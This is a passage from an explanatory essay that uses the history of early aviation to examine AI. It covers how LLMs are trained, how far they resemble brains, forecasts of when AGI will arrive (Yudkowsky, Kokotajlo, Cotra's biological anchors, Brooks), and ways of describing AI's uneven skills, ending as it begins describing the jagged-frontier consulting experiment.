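|---|---|---|---|
| Moving forward | Flapping wings | No | A propeller |
| Lift | Thin wings with a hollow underside | Yes, at low and moderate speeds | Wings with a flat underside and room for a strong internal beam |
| Tilting left or right | Twisting the wings | Yes, if the wings were thin and flexible | Ailerons, hinged flaps on the wings |
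| Turning the nose | No upright tail | No | An upright tail |

The third row describes the Wrights' own invention. A system of wires let the pilot twist the back edge of one wing downwards. That wing then met the air at a steeper angle and produced more lift, so the aircraft tilted towards the other side. *Invention & Technology* calls the method "bird-derived", and it was one of the Wrights' most important advances. Ailerons later worked better, particularly on faster aircraft with stiff wings.

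The sources disagree about the second row. Hayes and Ford say that engineers did not get the idea of the airfoil (the wing's cross-section) from nature, because a real bird's wing is too complicated and flexible to suggest it. *Invention & Technology* says that nearly all aircraft had airfoils that imitated birds' wings until near the end of the First World War. Both are probably partly right. Designers could copy the curve from a bird without knowing why it worked, and experiments then showed which features of the curve produced the lift.

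This makes copying look like a sensible way to begin. Hayes and Ford concede that when people knew almost nothing about flight, it was reasonable to copy as much of the bird as possible, if only to find out which parts were essential, such as whether the beak was needed for balance. In Hesse's terms, nearly every feature of the bird was still neutral, and inventors sorted the positive features from the negative ones by building things. The harm came later, when designers kept bird-like features out of habit. According to *Invention & Technology*, the curved, hollow underside probably delayed the self-supporting wing, because such thin wings needed external struts and wires for support.

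Biologists also learned about birds from aircraft. According to Whitby, many biologists in the 1920s believed that birds could soar because the sun warmed and expanded the air in their hollow bones. In 1928 a young pilot climbed in a glider by circling in a rising current of warm air. The glider had no hollow bones, so the biologists' explanation was wrong. An engineer who had relied on it to copy a bird would have copied the hollow bones, which soaring does not require.

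So the history of flight does little to support Wilkes's advice. It suggests instead that an inventor should study the natural example and be ready to abandon any part that turns out not to matter.

### Flying machines had aerodynamics, but nobody had laws of thought

Armer also expected the builders of thinking machines to need the laws of thought first, because people had needed the laws of aerodynamics before they could build aircraft. Whitby held much the same view in 1997. He thought nobody could build an intelligent machine without first understanding what intelligence is, and he wanted an account of intelligence that didn't refer to humans or machines.

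Aerodynamics has laws of this kind. The lift on a wing is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 S\, C_L,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $S$ the area of the wing and $C_L$ a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Feathers and metal do not appear in it, and it covers a gliding gull as well as an airliner. An engineer who has measured $C_L$ on a model can work out before take-off how fast an aircraft must go to lift its own weight. Doubling the speed, for instance, gives four times the lift.

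The people who built LLMs had no such equation for intelligence. What they had was a method for reducing errors. The smallest possible example has one adjustable number, or weight, $w$. The machine multiplies an input $x$ by $w$, and the trainer wants the answer to be $t$. The squared error is $E = (wx - t)^2$, and each step of training changes the weight in the direction that makes the error smaller:

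$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{dE}{dw} = w - 2\eta\, x\,(wx - t).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose $w = 0.5$, $x = 2$ and $t = 3$. The machine outputs 1, which is 2 too low. With $\eta = 0.1$ the new weight is $0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3$, and the next output is 2.6. After a few more steps the output is very close to 3.

It is hard to work out how much each of an LLM's billions of weights contributed to a mistake. Backpropagation does this by starting from the error at the output and working backwards through the model's many layers. Quanta Magazine traces its influence to a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, and notes that the method did not come directly from neuroscience. A lack of computing power held it back for a long time. Networks had only three layers in the 1990s, and grew to dozens and then hundreds in the 2010s, after researchers had learned to run many calculations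 at once.

The training rule specifies how to change a weight without requiring anyone to know what the weight does or what thinking is. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that we know every connection and weight in ChatGPT but still lack a deep understanding of how the model works. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was at OpenAI in its early days, described the builders' attitude in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025): "We're just finding that this works and we're doing it."

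Armer's premise was therefore wrong about AI, and not quite right about aircraft either. Hayes and Ford observe that aerodynamics advanced rapidly only once there were flying machines to experiment on. The theory and the machines developed together, and sometimes the machines were ahead of the theory.

LLM developers did use plenty of theory, including calculus, probability and statistics. They can also predict fairly well how a model's average error in guessing the next word will fall as they add data and computing power. But they extrapolate these predictions from earlier models, and can't use them to work out which skills will appear. To find out whether a new model can draft a contract, they have to train it and then try it. Anyone who argued that machine intelligence must be far off because nobody had explained intelligence was wrong to assume that builders needed that explanation first.

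### The kind of copying that worked

Hayes and Ford thought human conversation might always be beyond computers. Whitby expected that no machine would ever win the imitation game, partly because winning would be of little use. He thought work aimed at the game would produce curiosities like ELIZA. Jones and Bergen showed that LLMs were winning the game by 2025, at least in five-minute chats.

Large language models (LLMs) gained their abilities by imitating human output. In the first and longest stage of training, an LLM's only task is to match what people have written. Learning something about proofs and anecdotes helps it predict the next line of a proof or the end of an anecdote, and the resulting skills have proved useful for much more than conversation.

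Nobody trained an aircraft on the recorded movements of millions of birds, as AI models are trained on records of human behaviour. Writers who relied on the analogy therefore had no reason to expect a machine to gain skill by copying behaviour, because in aviation such copying had only been decorative.

Hayes and Ford were right about other things. The developers of LLMs were trying to build useful systems, not to win Turing's game. GPT-4.5's persona was the sort of disguise that Hayes and Ford had thought silly. They also predicted that piling up useful techniques without copying a human being would produce a machine "superhumanly accomplished in some ways, curiously inept in others". That describes LLMs fairly well, although people developed them in a different way.

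### Are today's models like brains?

A thinking machine may not need to copy the brain, but how far LLMs do so is still an open question. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as switches that are either on or off. The perceptron, a 1958 machine that learned by adjusting the weights of its connections, drew on the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that the brain strengthens the pathways it uses. Later, networks for recognising images borrowed from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on cats, which had shown that the brain processes vision through layers of cells that respond to increasingly complex shapes.

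This history counts against Wilkes's advice, which would have steered researchers away from neural networks altogether. For decades most of them preferred to write explicit rules, an approach that owed much less to biology, but neural networks eventually overtook it on language and vision.

The neuroscientists in Quanta Magazine nevertheless stress the differences. A human brain has 86 billion nerve cells and about 100 trillion connections. The cells vary enormously, and they signal by whether they fire, how strongly and how often. Even a maggot has a nerve cell with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that only signals how far the maggot's body has stretched. Matching the complexity of a single biological nerve cell takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. Slow-acting chemicals also switch whole regions of the brain from one mode to another, and the neurobiologist Mac Shine says he would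 have no idea where to put such chemicals in an artificial network. He thinks it makes more sense to treat artificial networks as a different kind of information processor.

The design of LLMs has moved further from the brain over time. They use the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017, which replaced recurrent networks. Recurrent networks feed their own activity back into themselves and so keep a running trace of recent events, somewhat as the brain does. A transformer instead processes all the words so far together, with a label on each to mark its position. It has no internal clock. The Transmitter notes that ChatGPT, if asked to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada, cannot do so properly without running a separate program.

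But there is also evidence that networks and brains come to represent things in similar ways. In one type of experiment, researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and to an image-recognition network. They use some of the pictures to derive a formula that predicts the monkey's brain activity from the network's activity, then test it on the rest. The Transmitter reports that the predictions were good, although nobody had designed the networks to recognise images the way a brain does. These results deserve weight because the test pictures were new to the formula. The MIT neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko and her team have also found similarities in how LLMs and people process sentences. However, all these findings concern patterns of activity, and two systems can arrive at similar patterns by different mechanisms, much as a gull and a glider have similar wings.

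Hurt, in *AI and the Human Brain*, quotes the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who thinks the resemblance is more than a metaphor and artificial units do something like what real nerve cells do. Hurt also reports a bolder claim, that the most biologically inspired models have turned out to be the best and that this is not a coincidence. The claim holds for neural networks, which outperformed hand-written rules, but not for transformers, which outperformed recurrent networks despite being less brain-like.

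Much of this disagreement is about what to compare LLMs with. If someone who knew only birds and airships were told that the Wrights' first aircraft was a kind of airship, they would be right to expect an engine and a pilot but wrong about what holds the machine up. Calling it a mechanical bird would correctly suggest wings, but also feathers. Similarly, a person who hears that an LLM is "just an algorithm" may think of long division and expect fixed rules that somebody wrote down. "A kind of artificial brain" better explains where an LLM's skills come from, because it suggests a large web of connections that training has adjusted. But it also suggests a body, a childhood and a memory of yesterday, which an LLM need not have.

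### Ghosts and animals

Karpathy offered a third comparison in October 2025, in response to Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on learning by trial and error. He described Sutton's aim as building something like an animal, which would learn everything from its own experience. Karpathy told Patel that this misdescribes both animals and LLMs. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned such a difficult skill, so evolution must have built most of it in. AI developers do not know how to rerun evolution. They instead train on what people have put on the internet, which produces what Karpathy called "ghosts or spirits", entirely digital things that mimic humans.

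Karpathy also called this first stage of training "crappy evolution", since it gives a model many built-in abilities to start from. Patel objected that evolution does not give animals their knowledge directly. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must provide a way to learn and leave the rest to experience. Karpathy agreed that the point was subtle. In his view, training on text gives a model both facts and general procedures for solving problems. He suspected that the facts get in the way because models rely on them too much, and he hoped researchers would find a way to remove some of them and keep the procedures.

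Although he warned against comparisons with animals, Karpathy found some likenesses to human memory surprisingly good. What a model learned in training is like a hazy recollection of something a person read a year ago, and the text in front of it during a conversation is like working memory. Patel supplied figures for this. Llama 3, a model from Meta, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The version with 70 billion weights, if each takes up 16 bits, stores

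$$\frac{70 \times 10^{9} \times 16 \text{ bits}}{15 \times 10^{12} \text{ tokens}} \approx 0.07 \text{ bits per token}$$

from its training. During a conversation it sets aside about 320 kilobytes for each token, roughly 35 million times as much. The comparison is rough, because bits of storage are not the same as useful information, but it does lead to practical advice. A model that has to answer questions about a book from memory will often be only roughly right, and it does much better if the user first gives it the chapter.

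The likeness holds only within a conversation. A person's brain can turn the day's events into lasting memories, partly during sleep. Karpathy complained that the models of 2025 could not do this, so a user could not simply tell them something and expect them to remember it. He thought fixing this and their other weaknesses would take about a decade.

He had set out the contrast earlier that month in a blog post, *Animals vs Ghosts*, which Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* dates to 1 October. He wrote that developers might gradually make their ghosts more like animals, or that the two might drift further apart, with LLMs staying permanently unlike any animal and still changing the world. In the second case, he wrote, ghosts might be to animals what planes are to birds.

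## Early aviation as a guide to when AI will arrive

Karpathy used the plane to describe what AI might become. Other writers use early aviation to judge when AI will arrive, and they usually start with badly wrong predictions of when the first flight would happen.

### Forecasts made just before the first flight

On 7 October 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had his piloted flying machine launched from a houseboat on the Potomac, and it fell straight into the river. Two days later a *New York Times* editorial called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco". According to IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*, the writer reasoned that evolution might need a thousand years to give easy flight to a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand if the bird had no wings at all. The writer concluded that mathematicians and mechanics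 might manage it in one to ten million years, provided they also overcame the low strength of their materials relative to weight. On the day the editorial appeared, Orville Wright wrote in his diary, "We started assembly today." The Wright brothers flew 69 days later, on 17 December.

The writer was making fun of Langley, so nobody should treat ten million years as a careful estimate. But people still make the same argument about AI, that engineers will take a very long time because evolution did. They assume that engineers search as slowly as evolution, which needs a generation for each trial, but the Wrights could redesign a wing over the winter and test it the following summer.

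Eminent scientists were pessimistic as well. That same month the astronomer Simon Newcomb published a case against human flight in *The Independent*, and *They Wouldn't Believe* names articles like his as one reason Americans dismissed the first reports about the Wrights. Newcomb thought it was practically proven that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* repeated his words a few years later, just after a pilot had made such a flight. Newcomb's claim covered only what was known when he wrote, and engines were improving every year.

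The most quoted failed prediction is Wilbur Wright's. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces a speech he gave in Paris in November 1908, in which he confessed that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He was recalling a private remark after seven years, and other versions exist. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's written recollection that flight would not come "within our lifetime", and Orville's later memory that his brother had said a thousand years. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but Wilbur clearly expected a long wait. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced less lift than they had calculated, and he judged the season a failure even though they had broken the distance record for gliding. The problem was partly the figures they had used for lift, which they could correct by measuring it themselves.

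### If experts would say "decades" either way

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky used Wilbur's remark to argue against waiting for a clear sign of AGI before working on its safety. He thinks no such sign will come. A fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. In a 1968 experiment, smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Many of the Wrights' acquaintances behaved rather similarly, avoiding the subject of the reported flights when they met the brothers because it was embarrassing.

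Wilbur Wright made his pessimistic forecast two years before he succeeded. Yudkowsky adds the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible and ran the first one three years later. Yudkowsky concedes that people who called flight decades away had been right for most of history. But he argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same to an expert whether a breakthrough is fifty years away or two.

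Probability theory makes the argument more exact. Let $s$ be the event that experts call a technology distant. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{near}\mid s)}{P(\text{far}\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid \text{near})}{P(s\mid \text{far})}\times\frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{far})}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that experts say "distant" 95% of the time when a technology is far off and 80% of the time when it is near. Someone who began with a 20% chance that it was near should lower that only to about 17% after hearing experts say "distant". If the two percentages were equal, the experts' opinion should not change the estimate.

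The forecasts by Wilbur Wright and Fermi cannot establish the 80% figure, however, because people remember them for being so wrong. A fair estimate would need forecasts collected in advance for many possible inventions, including some that never arrived. Optimistic forecasts also fail, and Turing's prediction for his imitation game was about 25 years too early. Yudkowsky's examples are a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI is decades away, but they are not evidence that it will arrive soon.

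Yudkowsky also offers a more practical test. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another said getting a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky reasoned that anyone who can rule something out for ten years should be able to list things to rule out for two.

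### One input that might have predicted the decade

Yudkowsky concluded from the history of aviation that it is very hard to forecast when a technology will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo drew a more hopeful lesson in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), that people could have used one measurable input to predict roughly when they would fly. Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a dialogue in which Shorty, who expects a short wait, and Longs, who expects a long one, have the same conversation twice.

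| | Flight, late 1800s | AI, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural example | Birds have wings and paddle through the air | Brains are giant neural networks |
| Decisive input | Engine power for a given weight | Size of the network and length of training |
| Threshold | The power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle | A network as big as a brain, trained for a human lifetime |
| Shorty's forecast | Flight within a few years of the threshold | Human-level AI within a few years of the threshold |
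| Longs's objection | Birds soar and steer in ways nobody understands | Brains learn from less data, and nobody knows why |

To check the flight column, he had an assistant collect figures for engines and plotted their power-to-weight ratios by date. The ratio rose and reached that of bird muscle around the time of the first flight. Fit people at their peak produce only about a tenth as much power per kilogram of muscle, so the first aircraft engines may also have been the first to be much better than a person pedalling.

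The data are rough. Figures for many engines have not survived, and most of the steam data points use the weight of a whole locomotive. The bird value comes from one species, though Kokotajlo points out that doubling or halving it would change the result little. He guessed the result before seeing the numbers, which makes it more credible, but he already knew when people had first flown.

Basic mechanics shows why the ratio matters. In level flight the lift equals the weight $W$, and the engine has to supply the power $P$ to overcome drag at speed $v$. If the machine produces $r$ times as much lift as drag, then

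$$P=\frac{W}{r}\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P}{W}=\frac{v}{r}.$$

A French account of the first flights, reproduced with *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, gives a 12-horsepower motor and a weight of 339 kilograms. It describes a flight of 266 metres in 59 seconds against a wind of 10 metres a second, so the speed through the air was about 14.5 metres a second. The lift-to-drag ratio $r$ therefore had to be at least 5.4, even if the propellers wasted nothing. With an engine twice as powerful for the same weight, the minimum would have been half that.

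The equation leaves out steering and balance. Langley's machine had a 52-horsepower engine, more than four times as powerful as the Wrights', but it crashed into the river twice. Kokotajlo's answer is that insight and experiment determined who flew first, while engines determined the decade in which it happened.

### Brute force, and why brains are complicated

He argues that AI allows the same trade between power and skill. A much cruder aircraft will fly if it has a far better engine, and researchers with ten times the computing power can likewise find a working design more easily. If that is still too hard, they can multiply by ten again. More power increases the number of designs that would work, but it does not make every design work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times as strong.

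As an illustration, he imagined a simple craft with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity does not do that. Several early experimenters had made the same mistake, and their machines swung like pendulums. Extra power makes some problems easier, but it does not help with others, such as keeping a craft steady.

Longs's strongest example is the brain, which is intricate, efficient and poorly understood. Kokotajlo replies that evolution would have produced a brain like this in any case. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so evolution had to pack its abilities into a small space. A childhood ten times as long would give an animal more chances to be eaten, which favours built-in instincts over learning. Evolution also tests refinements on millions of individuals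 anyway, which takes no extra resources. And some of the complexity may exist to make animals want to survive and reproduce, which has little to do with how clever they are.

The brain would probably look complicated whether or not a simple network ten times its size could do the same work, so its complexity hardly changes the odds in the formula above. This argument seems right, but it only removes a reason for thinking that AI is hard. Showing that AI is easy requires other evidence, and for this Kokotajlo relies on the record of larger networks performing better and on the precedent of flight, which he calls weak evidence.

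### The case from data efficiency

Kokotajlo rejects the argument that AI must be far away simply because the brain has some property that engineers cannot reproduce. Planes fly even though they use energy far less efficiently than birds. He would accept the argument if it also showed that AI needs the property and that researchers will not find it soon after they have enough computing power.

Kokotajlo thinks data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, comes closest. An AI that runs a company or leads an army cannot practise millions of times, because mistakes there can do serious harm and the world changes before it has learned. Larger networks learn from less data, but on the trend he sketches, even networks a hundred or more times larger would still need more data than people do. Decades of research had not closed the gap either. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but says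 he is not yet convinced. He had not checked its claims, some looked false to him, and he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight was impossible without a bird's efficiency or control.

Language models still need far more data than people do. At about 2.5 words a second, someone who listened to speech for 16 hours a day until age twenty would hear roughly a billion words. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten thousand times as many. Models have nevertheless become useful for programming and mathematics, which supports Kokotajlo's first reply, that AI may not need to be as data-efficient as people. But he had in mind work such as managing, where a person has to learn from a few experiences on the job. That requires the lasting memory that Karpathy found missing in 2025.

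### Twenty lifetimes of computing

Shorty's threshold for AI is open to a rough check. In a long report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the brain as a guide in several ways. Epoch AI describes one of these "anchors" as the computation a human brain performs while it matures. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is about $10^{15}$ operations a second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to

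$$10^{15}\times 10^{9}=10^{24}\ \text{operations}.$$

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about $2\times10^{25}$ floating-point operations by Epoch AI's estimate, or roughly twenty human lifetimes of computing. OpenAI has not published the figure.

This raw figure is much lower than the one Cotra used for forecasting. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives about $10^{27}$ for the lifetime anchor and $10^{28}$ for the median in her report. It explains that human inventions are usually less efficient than nature's, and that she gave this anchor only 5% of the weight. Most of the weight went to networks that do about ten times as much computing per second as a brain. For these she calculated

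$$\text{training computation}=F\times H\times K P^{\alpha},$$

where $F$ is the computation per second of the model's experience and $H$ is the number of seconds it must work before it can learn how well it did. The last term is the number of such episodes it needs, which grows with the number of adjustable weights $P$ at a rate set by the constants $K$ and $\alpha$. Cotra called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty. Raising it from a second to a year multiplies the answer by about thirty million.

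| What the estimate assumes | Operations | Multiple of GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's own computation over one lifetime | $10^{24}$ | 0.05 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, as CeSIA reports it | $10^{27}$ to $10^{28}$ | 50 to 500 |
| A large network that learns from feedback within seconds | about $10^{31}$ | 500,000 |
| A large network that waits years for feedback | about $10^{38}$ | 5 trillion |
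| All nervous systems since the first nerve cells | about $10^{41}$ | 5,000 trillion |

The threshold is much more uncertain for AI than for flight, which matters a great deal to the comparison. An engineer in 1890 could have measured the power of a pigeon's muscles to within a factor of about two, but the thresholds for AI differ by a factor of $10^{17}$. GPT-4 also reached the lifetime total without being a brain-sized network, because the total multiplies size by length of training and developers can train a much smaller network on far more text. Kokotajlo deliberately left both terms vague and said he was open to putting the threshold further away.

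Passing the raw mark did not bring AGI. GPT-4 could not work alone for long. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates that it had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR had measured this task length at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is as far as METR's tasks can measure reliably. Shorty allowed "a few years" after the threshold for working out the details. The progress since 2023 is about what he would have hoped for, but someone who puts the real threshold at $10^{28}$ and thinks developers are getting closer to it would also expect this progress.

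### How the forecast from computing power fared

Cotra's report put the most likely arrival in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed what had gone wrong. Cotra had correctly expected progress to come from computing power, and her estimate of how much companies would spend was close. But she assumed that better methods would make training only about 30% more efficient each year, when the improvement was closer to 200%. Her evidence came mainly from a single paper on image recognition, and she had said that she spent the least time on this part.

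The error matters because it compounds. Growth by a factor $g$ each year covers a gap of $n$ powers of ten in $n/\log_{10} g$ years. Cotra expected effective computing power (the amount of computing, adjusted for better methods) to grow by about 3.6 times a year, and Epoch AI's later data gave 10.7. On a gap of twelve powers of ten, which is the scale Alexander has in mind,

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10}3.6}\approx 22\ \text{years},\qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10}10.7}\approx 12\ \text{years}.$$

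Counting from 2020, the first gives about 2042 and the second about 2032. In the real model, growth can also slow down, which is one reason Cotra's own date was later. When John Crox put the newer numbers into an updated version of the model, it gave 2030.

Alexander regards this as a fairly good result for a forecast from one main input, since correcting a single growth rate removes most of the error. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The objection has force because nobody can check the threshold until a system has crossed it. Growth in computing can be measured, as growth in engine power could, but AI forecasters have no equivalent of the bird that engineers in the 1890s could use for comparison.

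### Fusion, alchemy and the choice of precedent

Kokotajlo chose a technology that succeeded, but the same dialogue could be written about fusion power. Shorty would point to the sun, name temperature and pressure as the decisive inputs, and say that stronger magnets will solve the remaining problems. Longs would answer that the sun holds its fuel together because it is enormous, and no power station can be that large. Researchers have worked on controlled fusion for about seventy years, but no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid yet.

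Alchemy is an even worse precedent. In a 1965 paper for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research with the alchemists' search for a way to make gold. The alchemists had plenty of furnaces, but heating lead cannot turn it into gold, because chemical reactions do not change one element into another. If AI researchers are scaling up the wrong input, adding more of it will not help them either.

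A defender of the flight comparison can reply that fusion and alchemy are the wrong comparisons, because animals do neither. Kokotajlo wanted a study of attempts to build something that living things already do. He expected it to show whether flight was typical, and said that if it was, this would be strong evidence for a short wait. Even then, human-level intelligence may be much harder to produce than flight, since it evolved only once, whereas flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. But it may also be rare because a large brain seldom helps an animal enough to justify the extra food it needs.

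### Climbing trees to reach the Moon

Dreyfus also likened progress in AI to climbing a tree to reach the Moon. The climber can truthfully report progress with every branch, but a 30-metre tree covers less than a ten-millionth of the distance, and at the top there is nothing further to climb. The comparison is a fair warning about benchmarks, since a rising score does not show that the same method will reach the goal. It works as a prediction only if the method has a limit, which may be harder to see in advance than the top of a tree.

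The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a more detailed analogy with aviation in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020). In his analogy, AI research since 1956 had got people into the air in balloons, kites and gliders, and in about 2010 deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, supplied the engine for powered flight. He expected the results to transform economies and daily life, as aircraft did. But he placed human-level intelligence on the Moon, which no winged aircraft can reach, however good, and the rockets that could get there work on different principles.

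Brooks also thinks people today know as little about what human-level intelligence requires as people two hundred years ago knew about what it takes to reach orbit. Surface gravity on a planet of given density rises in proportion to the planet's diameter. If the Earth were twice as wide, today's chemical rockets might not get people into orbit, and no one back then could have worked out whether they would be enough.

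Brooks acknowledges that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works." The comparison therefore illustrates his view but adds no evidence for it. His conclusion depends on the fact that wings cannot work beyond the atmosphere, because lift is proportional to the density of the air, which falls to almost nothing in space. He does not identify anything in AI that runs out in the same way. The supply of training text might, or the inability to learn on the job might be a similar barrier, but people would have to show this from how AI systems behave.

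A reader who commented on his post pointed out another difference, that there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon but there are many useful stages between present AI and a human mind. Events since 2020 fit the reader's picture better, as models first wrote passable paragraphs and later solved research problems in mathematics. These events do not refute Brooks, who had also predicted great usefulness. But he expected something else to eventually replace deep learning, and Alexander, writing in 2026, had not yet seen a change on that scale.

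Kokotajlo and Brooks draw opposite conclusions from the same history. Kokotajlo compares human-level AI to the flight at Kitty Hawk, when a good enough engine got people into the air, while Brooks compares it to reaching the Moon. No one can tell from the history of aviation which of them is right.

### Arrival dates forecast in 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 still differ widely. Alexander's impression is that the debate runs from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast in July 2026 for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a later median of 2050 among its experts, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since the system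 must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Somebody who accepts Kokotajlo's reading of aviation could arrive at any of these dates, depending on which row of the table of thresholds they choose. Definitions and wording also make a large difference. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading AI conferences in 2015. Those asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of this happening within 44 years. A randomly chosen group was asked about every *occupation* instead and gave a 50% chance within 121 years.

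## Describing uneven skills: from a many-dimensional scale to the jagged frontier

An AI system can be far better than people at one thing and much worse at another, but forecasts of human-level AI often treat human ability as a single level that machines will one day reach. Two careful observers can therefore disagree about whether a system has reached that level, and they need a way to describe uneven skills before they can settle the question.

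### Armer's vehicles

In his RAND paper of the early 1960s, Paul Armer treated thinking as a scale with many dimensions and explained the idea through transport. A jet, a ship, a Cadillac, a jeep and a person on foot can all get somewhere, and each is the best choice for something. The jet crosses an ocean in hours, but the ship carries far more freight. The Cadillac is more comfortable on roads, but the jeep does better where there are none. The person on foot is the slowest but is the only one of the five who can climb stairs.

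So nobody can say which vehicle is best without knowing the journey. Suppose each vehicle has a list of scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one for each dimension. One vehicle is plainly better than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. In all other cases an overall score needs weights,

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

and whoever chooses the weights can choose the winner.

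People can usefully rate one another with single scores because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test usually does fairly well on the others, so an employer can learn something from an exam grade about skills the exam did not cover. A machine's abilities may not go together in this way, but people who took ENIAC for a giant brain assumed that they did.

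Armer's comparison is sound, because mental tasks differ in what they require just as journeys do. But it doesn't show which dimensions matter or which ones machines will improve on next. It is a way of recording skills, so it can mislead if someone records them badly.

### Eagles, cuckoos and the future of bird jobs

A satirical essay from 2022, written with help from GPT-3, mocks judging a technology by a badly chosen list of skills. Its narrator thinks planes are overrated because no plane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can, and no plane can push a rival's eggs out of a nest like a cuckoo chick. The narrator dismisses flying high and fast as only doing well on benchmarks. The essay has him conclude that bird jobs, such as those of messenger pigeons and hunting hawks, are safe for the foreseeable future, that worried birds could learn to supervise planes,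 and that machines this limited surely cannot change how people travel or fight wars.

Planes do lack these skills, but the narrator is wrong to judge how little planes matter by counting the gaps, because the list includes only things birds do. Planes changed travel by carrying hundreds of people across oceans, which isn't on the list because no bird does it. A list of human skills that AI lacks similarly leaves out work that people never do, such as reading ten thousand contracts overnight.

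Some gaps do matter. A plane that could cross the Atlantic but not land would be useless to its passengers. How much a missing skill matters depends on whether the job needs it and whether something else can supply it. Planes cannot land in trees, for example, so people built runways for them.

### Moravec's rising water

Armer's dimensions come in no particular order, but the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed an order in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He imagined a "landscape of human competence" in which height shows how good people are at something. Arithmetic and rote memorization lie in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and the high peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which were important to human survival for a very long time. Moravec compared computer performance to water slowly flooding this landscape.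 The water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, displacing human calculators and record clerks, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

The picture explains why people misjudge machines. They live on the mountaintops and find walking and talking easy, so they take the lowlands, which cost them effort, for the difficult part. It also makes a prediction. If the water stands at level $W$ and task $i$ at height $h_i$, machines can do the task when

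$$W \ge h_i .$$

Since there is only one water level, machines that can do a task should be able to do everything that lies below it.

Moravec's water level describes individual machines badly. A pocket calculator can multiply long numbers but cannot chat, and GPT-3 could chat but could not reliably multiply, so no single level fits both. Moravec could answer that the water stands for everything computers can do between them. On that reading, his order has a mixed record. Computers mastered arithmetic and chess early, as he expected, and housework is still hard for robots. But language models were passing for people in short typed conversations, which belong to one of his peaks, by 2025. That was a year before they could solve nearly all of Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, which belong to his foothills.

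Five minutes of typed small talk covers only a small part of the "social interaction" peak, and mathematicians had used programs to prove some theorems for decades. A weakness of the map is that labels such as "theorem proving" and "social interaction" each cover tasks of very different difficulty, so machines may be able to do some of the tasks under a label but not others.

### An experiment on 758 consultants

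The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment that examined the work covered by one such label, business consulting. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, worked with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They first measured how well each consultant did without help, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

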